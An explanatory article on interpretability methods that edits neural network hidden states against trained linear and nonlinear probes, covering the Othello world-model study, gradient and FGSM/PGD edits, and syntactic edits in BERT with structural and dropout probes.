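# Counterfactual interventions through nonlinear probes on hidden states

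## Hidden states, probes and the difference between reading and using

A counterfactual intervention through a nonlinear probe tests whether a neural network uses information that researchers can read from its internal state. The researchers first train a small classifier, the probe, to recognise some property from that state. They then alter the state until the probe predicts a different value for the property, run the rest of the network on the altered state, and check whether the output changes to match the new value.

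In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to extend lists of moves in the board game Othello with a further legal move. The network received only the moves, never a board. In one example, the moves leave a white disc on tile E6. The researchers alter the numbers that the network holds for the latest move until a probe reads E6 as black. The list of moves is unchanged, but the network now predicts a different set of next moves that suits a board with a black disc on E6.

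### Tokens, layers and the hidden state

A transformer takes a sequence of tokens as input. In a language model, a token is a word or part of a word. In the Othello network, it is one of the 60 tiles where a player can place a disc (the four centre tiles are filled from the start). The network first looks up a vector for each token, a list of numbers learned in training, and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Li and colleagues used eight layers and vectors of 512 numbers.

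Each layer changes a token's vector by adding to it, twice. An attention module adds information that it collects from the vectors of other tokens (in the Othello network, only from earlier moves). A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then adds the result of a nonlinear calculation on that one token's vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, write the step as

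h′ₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Attnₖ(hₖ₋₁)

hₖ = h′ₖ + MLPₖ(h′ₖ)

where hₖ stands for the vectors after layer k. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation.) The vector after layer k is therefore the starting vector plus everything that the first k layers have added to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Its value for one token after one layer is the *hidden state*. Papers also call it an activation, an embedding or a representation.

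An eight-layer network that has processed 20 moves holds a grid of 8 × 20 hidden states. Only the last layer's hidden state for the latest move feeds the prediction directly. A final linear step uses it to compute a score for each of the 60 tiles, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

To study the hidden states at some layer k, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, cut the network in two at that point. The lower part, layers 1 to k, turns the input s into hidden states. The upper part, everything after layer k, turns the hidden states into the output y:

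y = upperₖ(lowerₖ(s))

The two parts run in sequence are the original network, but an experimenter can change the hidden states between them. The upper part depends on the input only through the hidden states at layer k, and it will compute an output from any vectors of the right length, including ones that the lower part would never produce.

### Linear and nonlinear probes

A probe is a separate classifier (or a regressor, if the property is a number) that takes a hidden state as input and predicts some property of the network's input. To train one for tile E6, researchers run many games through the network and store the hidden state after each move, together with the tile's true content (black, white or empty), which a short program can compute from the moves. They then adjust the probe's weights, but not the network's, by gradient descent to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is minus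 the logarithm of the probability the probe assigns to the true label. Li and colleagues trained their probes on 80% of the stored pairs and measured errors on the remaining 20%.

A linear probe has the form

p(x) = softmax(W x)

where x is the hidden state and W is a table of weights with one row for each possible value, so three rows of 512 weights for an Othello tile. Each row yields a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates, and the value with the largest sum gets the highest probability. A nonlinear probe has at least one hidden layer in between:

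p(x) = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂ x))

Here W₂ computes several weighted sums, ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and W₁ takes weighted sums of the results. This is a small MLP, much like the ones inside the network.

A toy case shows how linear and nonlinear probes differ. The hidden state has only two coordinates, a and b, and a tile is black when they have the same sign and white when their signs differ. The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are then black, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are white. Any weighted sum of a and b has the same average over the two black points as over the two white ones, so no threshold can separate the black points from the white ones, and a linear probe fails however much data it gets. A nonlinear probe with four hidden units succeeds. It computes ReLU(a + b), ReLU(−a − b), ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a), then adds the first two and subtracts the last two. The result is |a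 + b| − |a − b|, which is positive exactly when the signs agree.

Li and colleagues' linear probes misread more than 20% of tiles at every layer, while their best nonlinear probes misread under 2%. That gap depended on the labels. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that linear probes can read the board if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of black, white and empty.

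Researchers disagree about whether linear or nonlinear probes are better, and Davies and Khakzar (2024) set out the arguments in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*. In favour of linear probes, a network that ends in a linear classifier has to make its classes linearly separable by the last layer, so a linear probe there tests for information in the form the network needs. A more expressive probe, given enough data, can also learn the task itself, and its accuracy then reveals little about the network. In favour of nonlinear probes, the layers of a network are themselves nonlinear, and the early and middle ones don't have to represent information linearly. Both kinds of probe can find features the network does not use. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes a common belief that complex probes carry this risk whereas linear probes find features the network uses, but even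 a perfect linear readout can rest on information that plays no part in the output.

### Information present and information used

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with the sentence "The cats run across the yard". A probe may read from the hidden state that the subject is plural, but this doesn't show that plurality leads the network to predict "run" over "runs".

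Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether probes can detect a property that is useless for the network's task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. One version of the training data contained only the 69,652 sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes trained on a separate set of sentences to tell past from present were still right 78% to 83% of the time, against 50% for guessing. For networks trained on equally many pairs of mixed tense, the figure was 80% to 83%. A researcher could not have told from the probe results alone which networks were trained on data where tense could be useful.

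Much of the information came from the word vectors, which had been pretrained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, probe accuracy on tense fell from 75–84% to 60–63%. These networks were simpler than transformers, but a transformer can just as easily carry information that its later layers don't use.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe which claims a probing result supports. If a linear probe at layer 12 predicts the sentiment of a text with 92% accuracy, a researcher may claim that sentiment is linearly decodable from that layer. Claiming that the network computes or relies on sentiment there requires other evidence, because the probe can give identical results whether or not the network relies on it.

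Tucker and colleagues distinguish the features of a hidden state that the probe reads from those that the upper part of the network uses. The two sets may or may not overlap. Suppose that two coordinates, a and b, are equal on every ordinary input, +1 when the subject of the sentence is plural and −1 when it is singular. A linear probe reads a, the upper part reads b, and both give the right answer every time. More probing on ordinary sentences cannot distinguish this network from one whose upper part reads a. Changing the sentence cannot either, since replacing "cats" with "cat" flips both coordinates. The two networks can be distinguished by setting a to −1 inside the network on a plural sentence and leaving b alone. The probe's output then changes to singular, but the verb changes only if the upper part reads a.

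Researchers edit hidden states to test whether a network uses a property that a probe can read. Davies and Khakzar use the term causal probing for experiments that change what a probe detects and then measure the effect on the network's behaviour. Amnesic probing, an early form, removes from the hidden state everything that would let a linear probe predict the property, and measures how much worse the network's predictions become. Tucker and colleagues wanted to learn how a network uses a property as well as whether it does, so they needed to give the property a new value rather than erase it. They moved the hidden state in small steps that lower the probe's loss for the new value, a method that works with both linear and nonlinear probes. Li and colleagues used the same method to change the Othello board encoded in their network's hidden states.

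### Interventions and counterfactuals

Papers in this area often call the edited states "counterfactual", but the word has a narrower meaning in the theory of causation. Judea Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) sorts causal questions into three levels. Questions of association are about what we can infer about one thing from seeing another, written P(y | x). A probe's accuracy is evidence of this kind. Questions of intervention are about what happens if someone sets x to a chosen value, written P(y | do(x)), such as whether my headache will go if I take aspirin. Counterfactual questions are about how a past case would have turned out if something had been different, such as whether a headache that went after I took aspirin would have gone anyway. A controlled trial can answer the question about intervention but not the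 counterfactual one, because nobody can rerun the same afternoon for the same person without the pill.

A mathematical model of the system makes the rerun possible. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines a counterfactual in three steps. Abduction finds which values of the random influences are consistent with what happened. Action sets the variable of interest to its new value. Prediction runs the model again with those same random influences.

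In a language model, the random influence is the draw of the next word. Suppose that after "The key" the only two candidates are "is", with a score of 2, and "are", with a score of 1. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 73% and 27%. One way to draw a word is to add a random number to each score and pick the word with the larger total. If the random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, the draws match the softmax probabilities. Suppose the random numbers are 1.5 for "is" and 0.2 for "are". The totals are 3.5 and 1.2, so the word is "is". Now an edit to the hidden state swaps the two scores. This intervention raises the probability of "are" from 27% to 73%. The counterfactual is the word this same draw would have given after the edit, with the random numbers still 1.5 and 0.2. The totals become 2.5 and 2.2, so the word would still have been "is". Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues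 (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, generate whole counterfactual texts this way, after inferring random numbers compatible with the text the model first produced.

Most work on edited hidden states does not compute counterfactuals in the strict sense. Khorasani and colleagues sometimes use the customary term "counterfactual", but they acknowledge in a footnote that their experiments are more accurately called interventions, since they replace a hidden state without re-evaluating the system under the same randomness. Joshi and colleagues make the same criticism of research on network internals generally, saying that it performs the action step of a counterfactual but lacks the model of hidden influences that the other two steps, abduction and prediction, require.

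The point about randomness matters less than it seems for many experiments. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat a neural network as a deterministic causal model, in which a basic intervention replaces the rule that computes a variable with a constant. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, notes that the input and the intervention together determine all later hidden states and the output. Tucker and colleagues compare the probabilities that a network gives to words, before any random draw. Their comparison has no noise to hold fixed, so running the same input again with one hidden state changed meets Pearl's condition.

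It is harder to say which variable the experimenter has changed. If it is the hidden state, the network itself is the whole causal model. But the interesting claims are about the property, such as what the network would have predicted had E6 been black. Answering that as a counterfactual requires knowing what the hidden state would have been with a black disc on E6. Tucker and colleagues use the word "counterfactual" in this sense, but their procedure is not guaranteed to find that hidden state. Many different vectors can make a probe output "black", and the gradient steps arrive at one of them.

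In what follows, an *intervention* means changing a hidden state and running the upper part of the network on the result. "Counterfactual" has only the looser meaning used in this literature, a value other than the one the input produced. An *edited state* is what Tucker and colleagues call a counterfactual embedding.

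## How a gradient edit against a probe works

A gradient edit adjusts a hidden state until a trained probe outputs a value that the researchers have chosen, the *target value*. The probe's weights stay fixed during the edit, unlike in training, which adjusts the weights on fixed hidden states until the probe outputs the right values.

### The procedure and the update rule

To turn the white disc on E6 black inside the Othello network, researchers proceed as follows:

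1. Freeze the network and the trained probe, so that no weight in either changes from here on.
2. Choose a layer, a token and a target value, for example a middle layer, the latest move and "black".
3. Run the lower part of the network on the moves and take the hidden state x for that token.
4. Give x to the probe and compute the loss for the target value. With cross-entropy, the loss is 3.9 if the probe gives "black" a probability of 2%, and 0.02 if it gives 98%.
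5. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to x and move x a small distance against it.
6. Repeat the loss and gradient steps until a stopping rule ends the edit.
7. Put the edited state in the place of the original, run the upper part of the network, and compare the output with that of the unedited run.

The move against the gradient is

x′ = x − α · ∂L(p(x), target)/∂x

Here x is the current hidden state, x′ is its replacement, p(x) is the probe's output, and L is the loss, which measures how far p(x) is from the target. The derivative is a vector with one entry for each coordinate of x. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that coordinate increased, so subtracting the derivative lowers the loss. The step size α sets how far x moves.

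This search doesn't use the network's output, and the final comparison depends on that. Khorasani and colleagues take the gradient from the output instead. For "The key … on the table", they raise the score of "are" and lower the score of "is". This needs no probe, so it avoids the risk that the probe's boundary between singular and plural differs from the network's. But the edit is chosen to change the verb, so a changed verb is no longer evidence that the network relies on grammatical number.

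The form of the probe determines which way x can move. For a linear probe, p(x) = softmax(W x), the gradient is

Wᵀ (p(x) − t)

where t has a 1 for the target value and 0 elsewhere. If the property has only two values, this is always a multiple of the difference between the two rows of W, and every hidden state moves along the same line. For the nonlinear probe softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂ x)), the gradient is

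W₂ᵀ D(x) W₁ᵀ (p(x) − t)

where D(x) keeps the probe's hidden units that are active at x and sets the others to zero. Different units are active for different hidden states, so two inputs can move in different directions towards the same target value, and the direction can turn during a single edit.

If the probe doesn't use a coordinate, the gradient there is zero and the edit doesn't change it. This can hide a real effect when later layers use a second copy of the information, stored in coordinates the probe doesn't use. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, therefore train the probe with dropout, which hides a random subset of the coordinates in each training batch, so that the probe learns to use every copy.

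### Two forerunners

Two earlier projects used a classifier's gradient to change a network's internal state, though for other purposes. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sentence word by word and carries a memory forward. It often predicted the wrong verb form when several words separated the verb from its subject. They trained diagnostic classifiers (probes) to predict whether the verb should be singular or plural. Then they paused the LSTM just after the subject, used the gradient to move its state slightly towards the correct grammatical number, and let it read the rest of the sentence.

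Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on sentences that were grammatical but meaningless. For instance, after "An official estimate issued in 2003", the LSTM originally gave "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests", but the edit made "suggests" clearly more likely. The edit requires the right answer in advance, so it isn't a practical way to correct a language model. But the gain is good evidence that the LSTM uses the information the classifiers detect.

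In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) use gradient steps to control the topic and tone of GPT-2's text. Before each new token, they take 3 to 10 steps that make an attribute such as positive sentiment more likely according to a small classifier. They change the keys and values, the vectors through which attention draws on earlier tokens, rather than the hidden states. They also rescale the gradient by its length, so step size depends less on how steep the loss is.

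When Dathathri and colleagues used the classifier's gradient alone, the text soon became unrealistic. They therefore added a term that penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the edited and unedited predictions. It is hard to add the same term to a test of whether a network uses a property, because the term limits the change in output that the test is meant to measure.

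### Design choices

In *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023) edited the masked word's hidden state after the final layer of BERT and RoBERTa, language models that fill in a masked word. The prediction is computed from that vector alone, so the network cannot recover the old value from other tokens. After an edit at an earlier layer, the remaining layers can do more with the new value, but they can also restore the old one. Li and colleagues therefore repeat the edit over several successive layers.

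Tucker and colleagues made their edits with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts each coordinate's step size based on its recent gradients, using a learning rate of 0.0001. Li and colleagues report that their edits worked with various optimisers, step sizes and numbers of steps.

Cross-entropy loss can always fall a little further, so the edit needs a stopping rule. Stopping as soon as the probe favours the target value leaves the state just across the probe's boundary, which may be too small a change to affect the later layers. Tucker and colleagues continued until the loss had failed to improve for 5,000 updates in a row. Waiting for as few as 50 gave similar results, and one edit took less than a minute on a desktop computer.

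In the 2022 paper, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues instead ran the edit until the probe's loss fell to a chosen value, and they varied that value. BERT's predictions changed more when the value was lower. The size of an effect therefore depends partly on the stopping rule, and a weak effect may only mean that the edit stopped early.

**Protecting other properties.** The hidden state that encodes E6 also encodes the other 63 tiles, and an edit aimed at one tile may disturb the rest. Li and colleagues tried adding the probe's losses for the other tiles, with their current contents as the correct answers:

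L = L(E6, black) + β · (sum of L(tile, current content) over the other tiles)

The weight β sets how much the other tiles count. Without the extra term, the network averaged 0.22 errors per case when predicting the legal moves for the edited board. With β between 0.1 and 0.9, the average ranged from 0.19 to 0.77, and eight of the nine weights gave worse results than omitting the term. Such a term can only protect properties for which the researchers have a probe.

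**Limiting the size of the change.** Davies and colleagues object that Tucker and colleagues' edits may move the hidden state any distance, and so may damage much else that it encodes. They allow no coordinate to change by more than a limit ε, which is written

‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The left side, the max norm, is the largest change in any single coordinate. They chose ε = 0.1 because at 0.3 even random changes did considerable damage to the models' predictions, and below 0.1 too few predictions changed on the smaller test sets. A limit of 0.1 still allows a fair amount of movement overall. If all 768 coordinates of a BERT hidden state change by 0.1, the state moves a straight-line distance of 2.8. Limiting the size of the change doesn't guarantee that the result resembles a state the network would produce by itself.

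### FGSM and PGD

Two standard methods search within such a limit. The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) takes a single step:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∂L(p(x), target)/∂x)

The sign function replaces each nonzero entry of the gradient with +1 or −1, so each of those coordinates moves by exactly ε, however strongly the loss depends on it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived FGSM by treating the loss as linear near x. If the loss were linear, this step would lower it as much as any change of at most ε per coordinate could. For a nonlinear probe, the linear treatment is only an approximation, and it gets worse as ε grows. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest change that works.

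*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ − α · sign(∂L(p(xₜ), target)/∂xₜ))

If a coordinate has moved more than ε from its original value, the projection Π sets it to the nearest permitted value. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) presents PGD as the strongest attack that uses only gradients. Davies and colleagues take 40 steps of size ε/10, so a coordinate can reach its limit in 10 steps and move back during the remaining 30 if its gradient changes sign.

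The sign in front of the step often causes confusion. Goodfellow and colleagues use a plus because they want to raise the loss for the correct label and don't mind which wrong label results. An edit towards a chosen value needs a minus because it must lower the loss for that value, as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains. Davies and colleagues print a plus in their FGSM formula for the target value, but they describe a step that lowers the loss.

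Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, applied both methods to BERT with 29 values of ε from 0.005 to 5. They also tried AutoAttack, a collection of attacks that includes a version of PGD that sets its step size automatically.

### Why this is also an adversarial attack

FGSM and PGD come from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a classifier fail. In a well-known case, a change too faint to see makes an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon. The calculation is the same when a hidden state replaces the image and a probe replaces the image classifier. Davies and colleagues describe Tucker and colleagues' method as a targeted attack, meaning that it aims at a chosen value, with no limit on the size of the change.

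A gradient edit against a probe resembles an adversarial attack, which can succeed without changing anything meaningful. Goodfellow and colleagues explain this with a weighted sum. If there are n weights with an average size of m, and each coordinate moves by ε in the direction that raises the sum, the sum increases by ε·m·n. For a linear probe on 768 coordinates with weights of size 0.05, moving every coordinate by 0.1 in this way raises the sum by 0.1 × 0.05 × 768 = 3.84, which can raise the probability of the target value from 10% to 84%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the sum by about 0.14. A gradient edit can therefore change a probe's output through hundreds of tiny changes that add up, without a large change to anything the network uses.

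Tucker and colleagues reply that their edits are better understood as a guided search. An attack on an image classifier is meant to produce a wrong answer, whereas their test sentences are ambiguous and every target value is a valid reading. In "The girl saw the boy with the telescope", either the girl or the boy may have the telescope, and the edit selects one reading. They also want the network's output to change along with the probe's. If only the probe's output changes, the result is still informative because it indicates that the probe and the network rely on different features.

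The reply justifies the choice of target value, but not the path the gradient steps take to reach it. Checking the network's output is a better safeguard, because an edit that merely exploits quirks of the probe has no obvious reason to shift the network's predictions towards the matching reading. However, Goodfellow and colleagues note that the same adversarial example often fools several classifiers with different designs or training data, so an edit that fools the probe might also fool the later layers.

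Attacks on internal representations can also produce meaningful changes. Davies and colleagues took their idea from Kos, Fischer and Song, who studied a network that compresses images into codes and reconstructs them. Kos, Fischer and Song altered a code to make a classifier assign it to a target class, and the image reconstructed from the altered code resembled that class.

### One target value, different changes

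Even when an edit changes something the network uses, the target value alone doesn't determine what that is. The made-up tile that served earlier to compare linear and nonlinear probes is small enough to work out on paper. Its hidden state is (a, b), and its colour is the sign of a·b (positive for black, negative for white), which no linear probe can read. A nonlinear probe can read it with the logit

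f(a, b) = k·a·b, with k > 0

The probe turns this score into a probability of black, σ(f) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ). If the target value is white, the loss is L = log(1 + eᶠ), and its derivatives are

∂L/∂a = s·b and ∂L/∂b = s·a, where s = k·σ(k·a·b)

Since s is always positive, each coordinate moves at a rate set by the other. With k = 1 and α = 0.1, the first step moves the point from (1, 1.5) to (0.877, 1.418) and lowers the probability of black from 82% to 78%.

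As the steps become very small, the path approaches a smooth curve called the gradient flow, with da/dt = −s·b and db/dt = −s·a. Along this curve,

d(b² − a²)/dt = 2b·(−s·a) − 2a·(−s·b) = 0

so b² − a² keeps its starting value. From (1, 1.5), that value is 1.25. The probe's answer changes when a reaches zero, and at that moment b = √1.25 = 1.118. After that a is negative, while b has shrunk a little but kept its sign. From (1.5, 1), the reverse happens: b changes sign, and a has fallen to 1.118 at the crossing. From (1, 1), the two coordinates stay equal and shrink towards zero together. The gradient vanishes at the origin, so the edit stalls there with the probe at 50%. A small random push would free it, and would also decide which coordinate changes sign.

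The size-limited methods can also fail here. From (1, 1.5), FGSM subtracts ε from both coordinates. With ε = 0.8, the tile stays black because no white state lies within the limit. With ε = 1.2, FGSM reaches (−0.2, 0.3), which is white. With ε = 1.6, it reaches (−0.6, −0.1), which is black again because both signs have flipped. PGD with the same limit of 1.6 and steps of 0.16 avoids this overshoot because the gradient for b reverses once a is negative, and b starts to rise.

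Suppose a is positive when it is Black's turn, and b is positive when the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. The disc is then black exactly when the signs agree. The edit towards "white" changes whose turn it is if it starts from (1, 1.5), but changes who owns the disc if it starts from (1.5, 1). The probe's output is "white" in both cases, but the later layers could produce quite different moves.

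## Editing the parse of ambiguous sentences in BERT

Some English sentences can be parsed in two ways, and the parse can determine which word fits a gap or what the answer to a question is. Tucker and colleagues (2021) used such sentences to test gradient edits on BERT. They edited the hidden states towards one parse or the other and checked whether BERT's output changed to match.

### Parse trees as distances and depths

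A dependency parse tree links each word in a sentence, except the root, to the word it depends on. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", an example from the blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, "chef" is linked to "was" because the chef is out of food. "Store" comes right before "was" but is four links away from it in the tree. The number of links between two words is their distance, and a word's depth is its distance from the root. The distances are enough to recover the links, since two words at distance 1 are linked. The depths give the direction of each link, because the deeper word depends on the shallower one.

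Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, designed one probe for each of these quantities. The distance probe multiplies the hidden states of words i and j by a matrix B and takes the squared straight-line distance between the results:

distance(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

The depth probe has its own matrix and takes a squared length:

depth(i) = ‖B hᵢ‖²

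Training adjusts B to reduce the average absolute difference between these numbers and the true ones in the Penn Treebank, a large collection of parsed sentences. Hewitt and Manning used squared distances because they worked better in practice. The likely reason is that squared distances can match a tree exactly. Suppose each link in the tree is a step of length 1 in its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. By Pythagoras, two words n links apart are then separated by a straight-line distance of √n, so the squared distance is n. Unsquared distances often cannot match a tree. For example, a word with three neighbours would have to lie exactly halfway between each pair of them, which is impossible.

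At layer 15 of BERT-large, the distance probe recovered 82.5% of the links, and the depth probe found the root in 89.4% of sentences. Linking each word to the next one recovers 48.9% of the links.

Researchers call these probes linear because B only takes weighted sums. The squaring still makes the gradient depend on the hidden states. If the distance probe places two words too far apart, a gradient step moves hᵢ in the direction

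−BᵀB(hᵢ − hⱼ)

and moves hⱼ the opposite way. The two words come closer together, but only in the directions that B reads. Tucker and colleagues also built nonlinear versions of the distance probe, with two or three layers, ReLU and a hidden size of 1,024. Deeper depth probes gave much the same results as the linear one, so the paper leaves them out.

### One sentence with two trees

In "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", the blank is a masked word that BERT has to predict. If the word is "were", the woman saw that the boy and the dog were both falling. If it is "was", the sentence joins two statements, that the woman saw the boy and that the dog was falling.

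In a standard dependency tree for the "were" reading, "falling" depends on "saw", "boy" depends on "falling", and "dog" depends on "boy". For the "was" reading, "boy" and "falling" both depend on "saw", and "dog" depends on "falling". Several distances differ as a result:

| Pair of words | Distance in the "were" tree | Distance in the "was" tree |
|---|---|---|
| boy, dog | 1 | 3 |
| boy, falling | 1 | 2 |
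| dog, falling | 2 | 1 |
| saw, boy | 2 | 1 |

An edit towards the "were" tree changes the hidden states of the sentence's words until the probe's distances match that tree's as closely as possible. For example, it reduces the probe's distance between "boy" and "dog".

If BERT uses the structure the probe reads, this edit should make plural verbs more likely, and an edit towards the "was" tree should make them less likely. The probe's loss contains only distances, so it doesn't directly reward plural or singular verbs.

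### Two versions of BERT and four sets of sentences

Tucker and colleagues tested two versions of BERT. One was BERT-large, trained to fill in masked words. The other was trained further on SQuAD, a collection of questions whose answers are stretches of a given text, to mark where each answer starts and ends. For each version, they trained the depth probe and the three distance probes (linear, two-layer and three-layer) at each of the 25 layers, counting the initial word vectors as a layer. This made 200 probes, each trained on 5,000 treebank entries.

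They made two sets of sentences for each version:

| Set | Items | Example | Outputs that fit the two readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 243 | The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling. | "were" or "was" |
| NP/Z | 60 | When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran. | an adverb ("immediately") or a noun or pronoun ("she") |
| Relative clause | 192 | The tall women and poor men who were corrupt paid the judge. Who was corrupt? | "The tall women and poor men" or "poor men" |
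| Prepositional phrase | 144 | The girl saw the boy with the telescope. Who had the telescope? | "The girl" or "the boy" |

The name NP/Z refers to what follows the first verb. In "When the dog scratched the vet she ran", "scratched" has a noun phrase (NP) as its object. In "When the dog scratched the vet immediately ran", "scratched" has no object (zero, or Z), and "the vet" is the subject of "ran". Twenty-four of the NP/Z sentences came from an earlier psycholinguistic study, and the researchers generated the other 36 from a template. The other three sets came entirely from templates.

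The edits used the optimiser settings and stopping rule described earlier. For the masked-word version, the researchers took the total probability of a short list of candidate words and measured the share that went to words fitting one reading. The coordination list contained "was", "is", "were", "are" and "as". The NP/Z list had 18 words, collected from the most likely predictions before and after editing. For the question-answering version, the researchers measured the probability that the answer starts in the first noun phrase, such as "The tall women".

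The researchers compared edited with unedited outputs, and also compared edits towards the two trees. The second comparison matters because any edit might disturb the network, but there is no obvious reason why a general disturbance would favour "were" after one edit and "was" after the other. They used one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank tests with a threshold of p < 0.01. This test ranks the per-sentence differences between two conditions by size and checks whether the ranks of the positive differences add up to more than chance would predict.

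This design may make the results look somewhat cleaner than they are. Since the candidates' probabilities always add up to 100%, the measure cannot show whether an edit also moved probability to unrelated words. The 243 coordination sentences are all the combinations of three options in each of five slots, so they are far from independent examples of English. The tests can establish a consistent effect on these templates, but they are weaker evidence about sentences in general.

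### What the edits changed in 2021

All the probes decoded syntax well from both versions of BERT, and the nonlinear distance probes outperformed the linear one. But edits made with the different probes had very different effects.

In the masked-word version, edits through the distance probes changed the predictions as grammar requires. With the three-layer probe, the edit towards the "were" tree made plural words more likely than the edit towards the "was" tree at layers 4 to 21. It also raised their probability significantly above the unedited level at layers including 6 to 14. For the NP/Z sentences, the edit towards the adverb reading made adverbs more likely than the opposite edit did at layers 5 to 19. It also raised their probability above the unedited level at layers 4 to 13, but not reliably at layers 14 to 19.

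In one NP/Z sentence, BERT originally predicted "it" or "they". An edit at layer 5 towards the adverb reading made words such as "suddenly" more likely, while the opposite edit made nouns and pronouns more likely. Trees rebuilt from the edited states contained the links of the target parses.

Edits through the linear distance probe had the same kind of effect as edits through the two- and three-layer versions, but a weaker one. Edits through the depth probe had small, inconsistent effects. Tucker and colleagues concluded that the masked-word version of BERT uses a representation of syntax resembling tree distance. They also argued that the usual advice to prefer simple probes may be misleading, since the more complex probes came closer to the representation the network uses.

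The results support the claim that the edited information has a causal effect, but that information may not be purely structural. A masked word's hidden state can already contain a tentative prediction of "were" or "was". A flexible probe could use that prediction as a clue to the tree, and an edit could then change the predicted verb directly instead of changing the parse BERT uses to predict it. The NP/Z results don't rule this out, because a predicted adverb or pronoun could serve as a clue in the same way.

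In the version of BERT fine-tuned for question answering, the edits had no consistent effect with any probe. The answer depended more on which layer was edited than on the target tree. The trees rebuilt from the edited states were correct, so the edits had changed what the probe read. Tucker and colleagues suggested that this version had not learned to use the syntax the probes detect, though they acknowledged that their results could not prove it. Their suggestion seemed consistent with an earlier finding that such fine-tuning moves BERT's representations further from human ones.

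### Two copies of the same information

A year later, Tucker and colleagues showed how an edit could give a null result even when the network uses syntax. If the hidden state holds the same syntactic information twice, the edit may change only the copy that the probe uses and not the copy that the later layers use.

The earlier example with two coordinates, a and b, shows why training doesn't prevent this. Both are +1 for one reading and −1 for the other. A linear probe predicts w₁a + w₂b. Because a always equals b, only the sum of the weights affects the prediction, so the weights (1, 0) work as well as (0, 1) or (0.5, 0.5). But if training finds (1, 0), a gradient edit changes a and leaves b as it was.

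The solution proposed in 2022 is the *dropout probe* mentioned earlier. Because its training sets random coordinates to zero, a probe that relies on one copy fails whenever that copy is missing. In the example, if dropout removes each coordinate with probability α and q = 1 − α, the expected squared error is

(q(w₁ + w₂) − 1)² + qα(w₁² + w₂²)

For a given sum of the weights, the second term is smallest when the weights are equal. At α = 0.4, the best probe that reads only one coordinate has an expected error of 0.40, and the best probe that reads both has 0.25. Training therefore favours equal weights, and a gradient edit with equal weights moves both copies equally. The real probes are nonlinear and have hundreds of inputs, so dropout makes them more likely to use every copy but does not guarantee it.

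To find out whether BERT stores syntax redundantly, Tucker and colleagues estimated *mutual information*, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They measured how much information 768-number hidden states from layer 4 of several versions of BERT-base carried about each word's depth in the parse tree, in nats (units based on natural logarithms; 1 nat is about 1.44 bits). For the masked-word version, the first 384 numbers carried 2.2 nats, the other 384 carried 2.6, and the whole state carried 2.7. The whole would have carried 4.8 nats if the halves had carried separate information, so much of the information was in both halves. For the question-answering version, the halves carried 2.7 and 2.8 nats, and the whole carried 2.8.

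These estimates come from a neural network trained to find a lower bound on the mutual information. If the bound were looser for the whole state than for the halves, the estimates would overstate the overlap. But the gap is wide, and the argument would fail only if almost all of the overlap disappeared. The test doesn't show whether an ordinary probe and BERT's later layers rely on different copies, and finding out requires editing the hidden states.

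### The results with dropout probes

The 2022 experiments used three-layer nonlinear probes for both distance and depth, with dropout rates from 0 to 0.9. A rate of 0 gives an ordinary probe, so the experiments could compare the old method with the new one. For each setting, Tucker and colleagues trained five probes with different random seeds for up to 100 passes through the data, compared with a maximum of 30 in the earlier work.

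In the masked-word version with ordinary probes, distance edits again worked and depth edits had little or no effect. With a dropout rate of 0.4, both kinds worked, and the effects were much larger. This overturned the 2021 finding that depth edits do little. The earlier depth probe had apparently missed the copies of the information that BERT used, and its failure had been wrongly taken as a sign that BERT relies on distance rather than depth.

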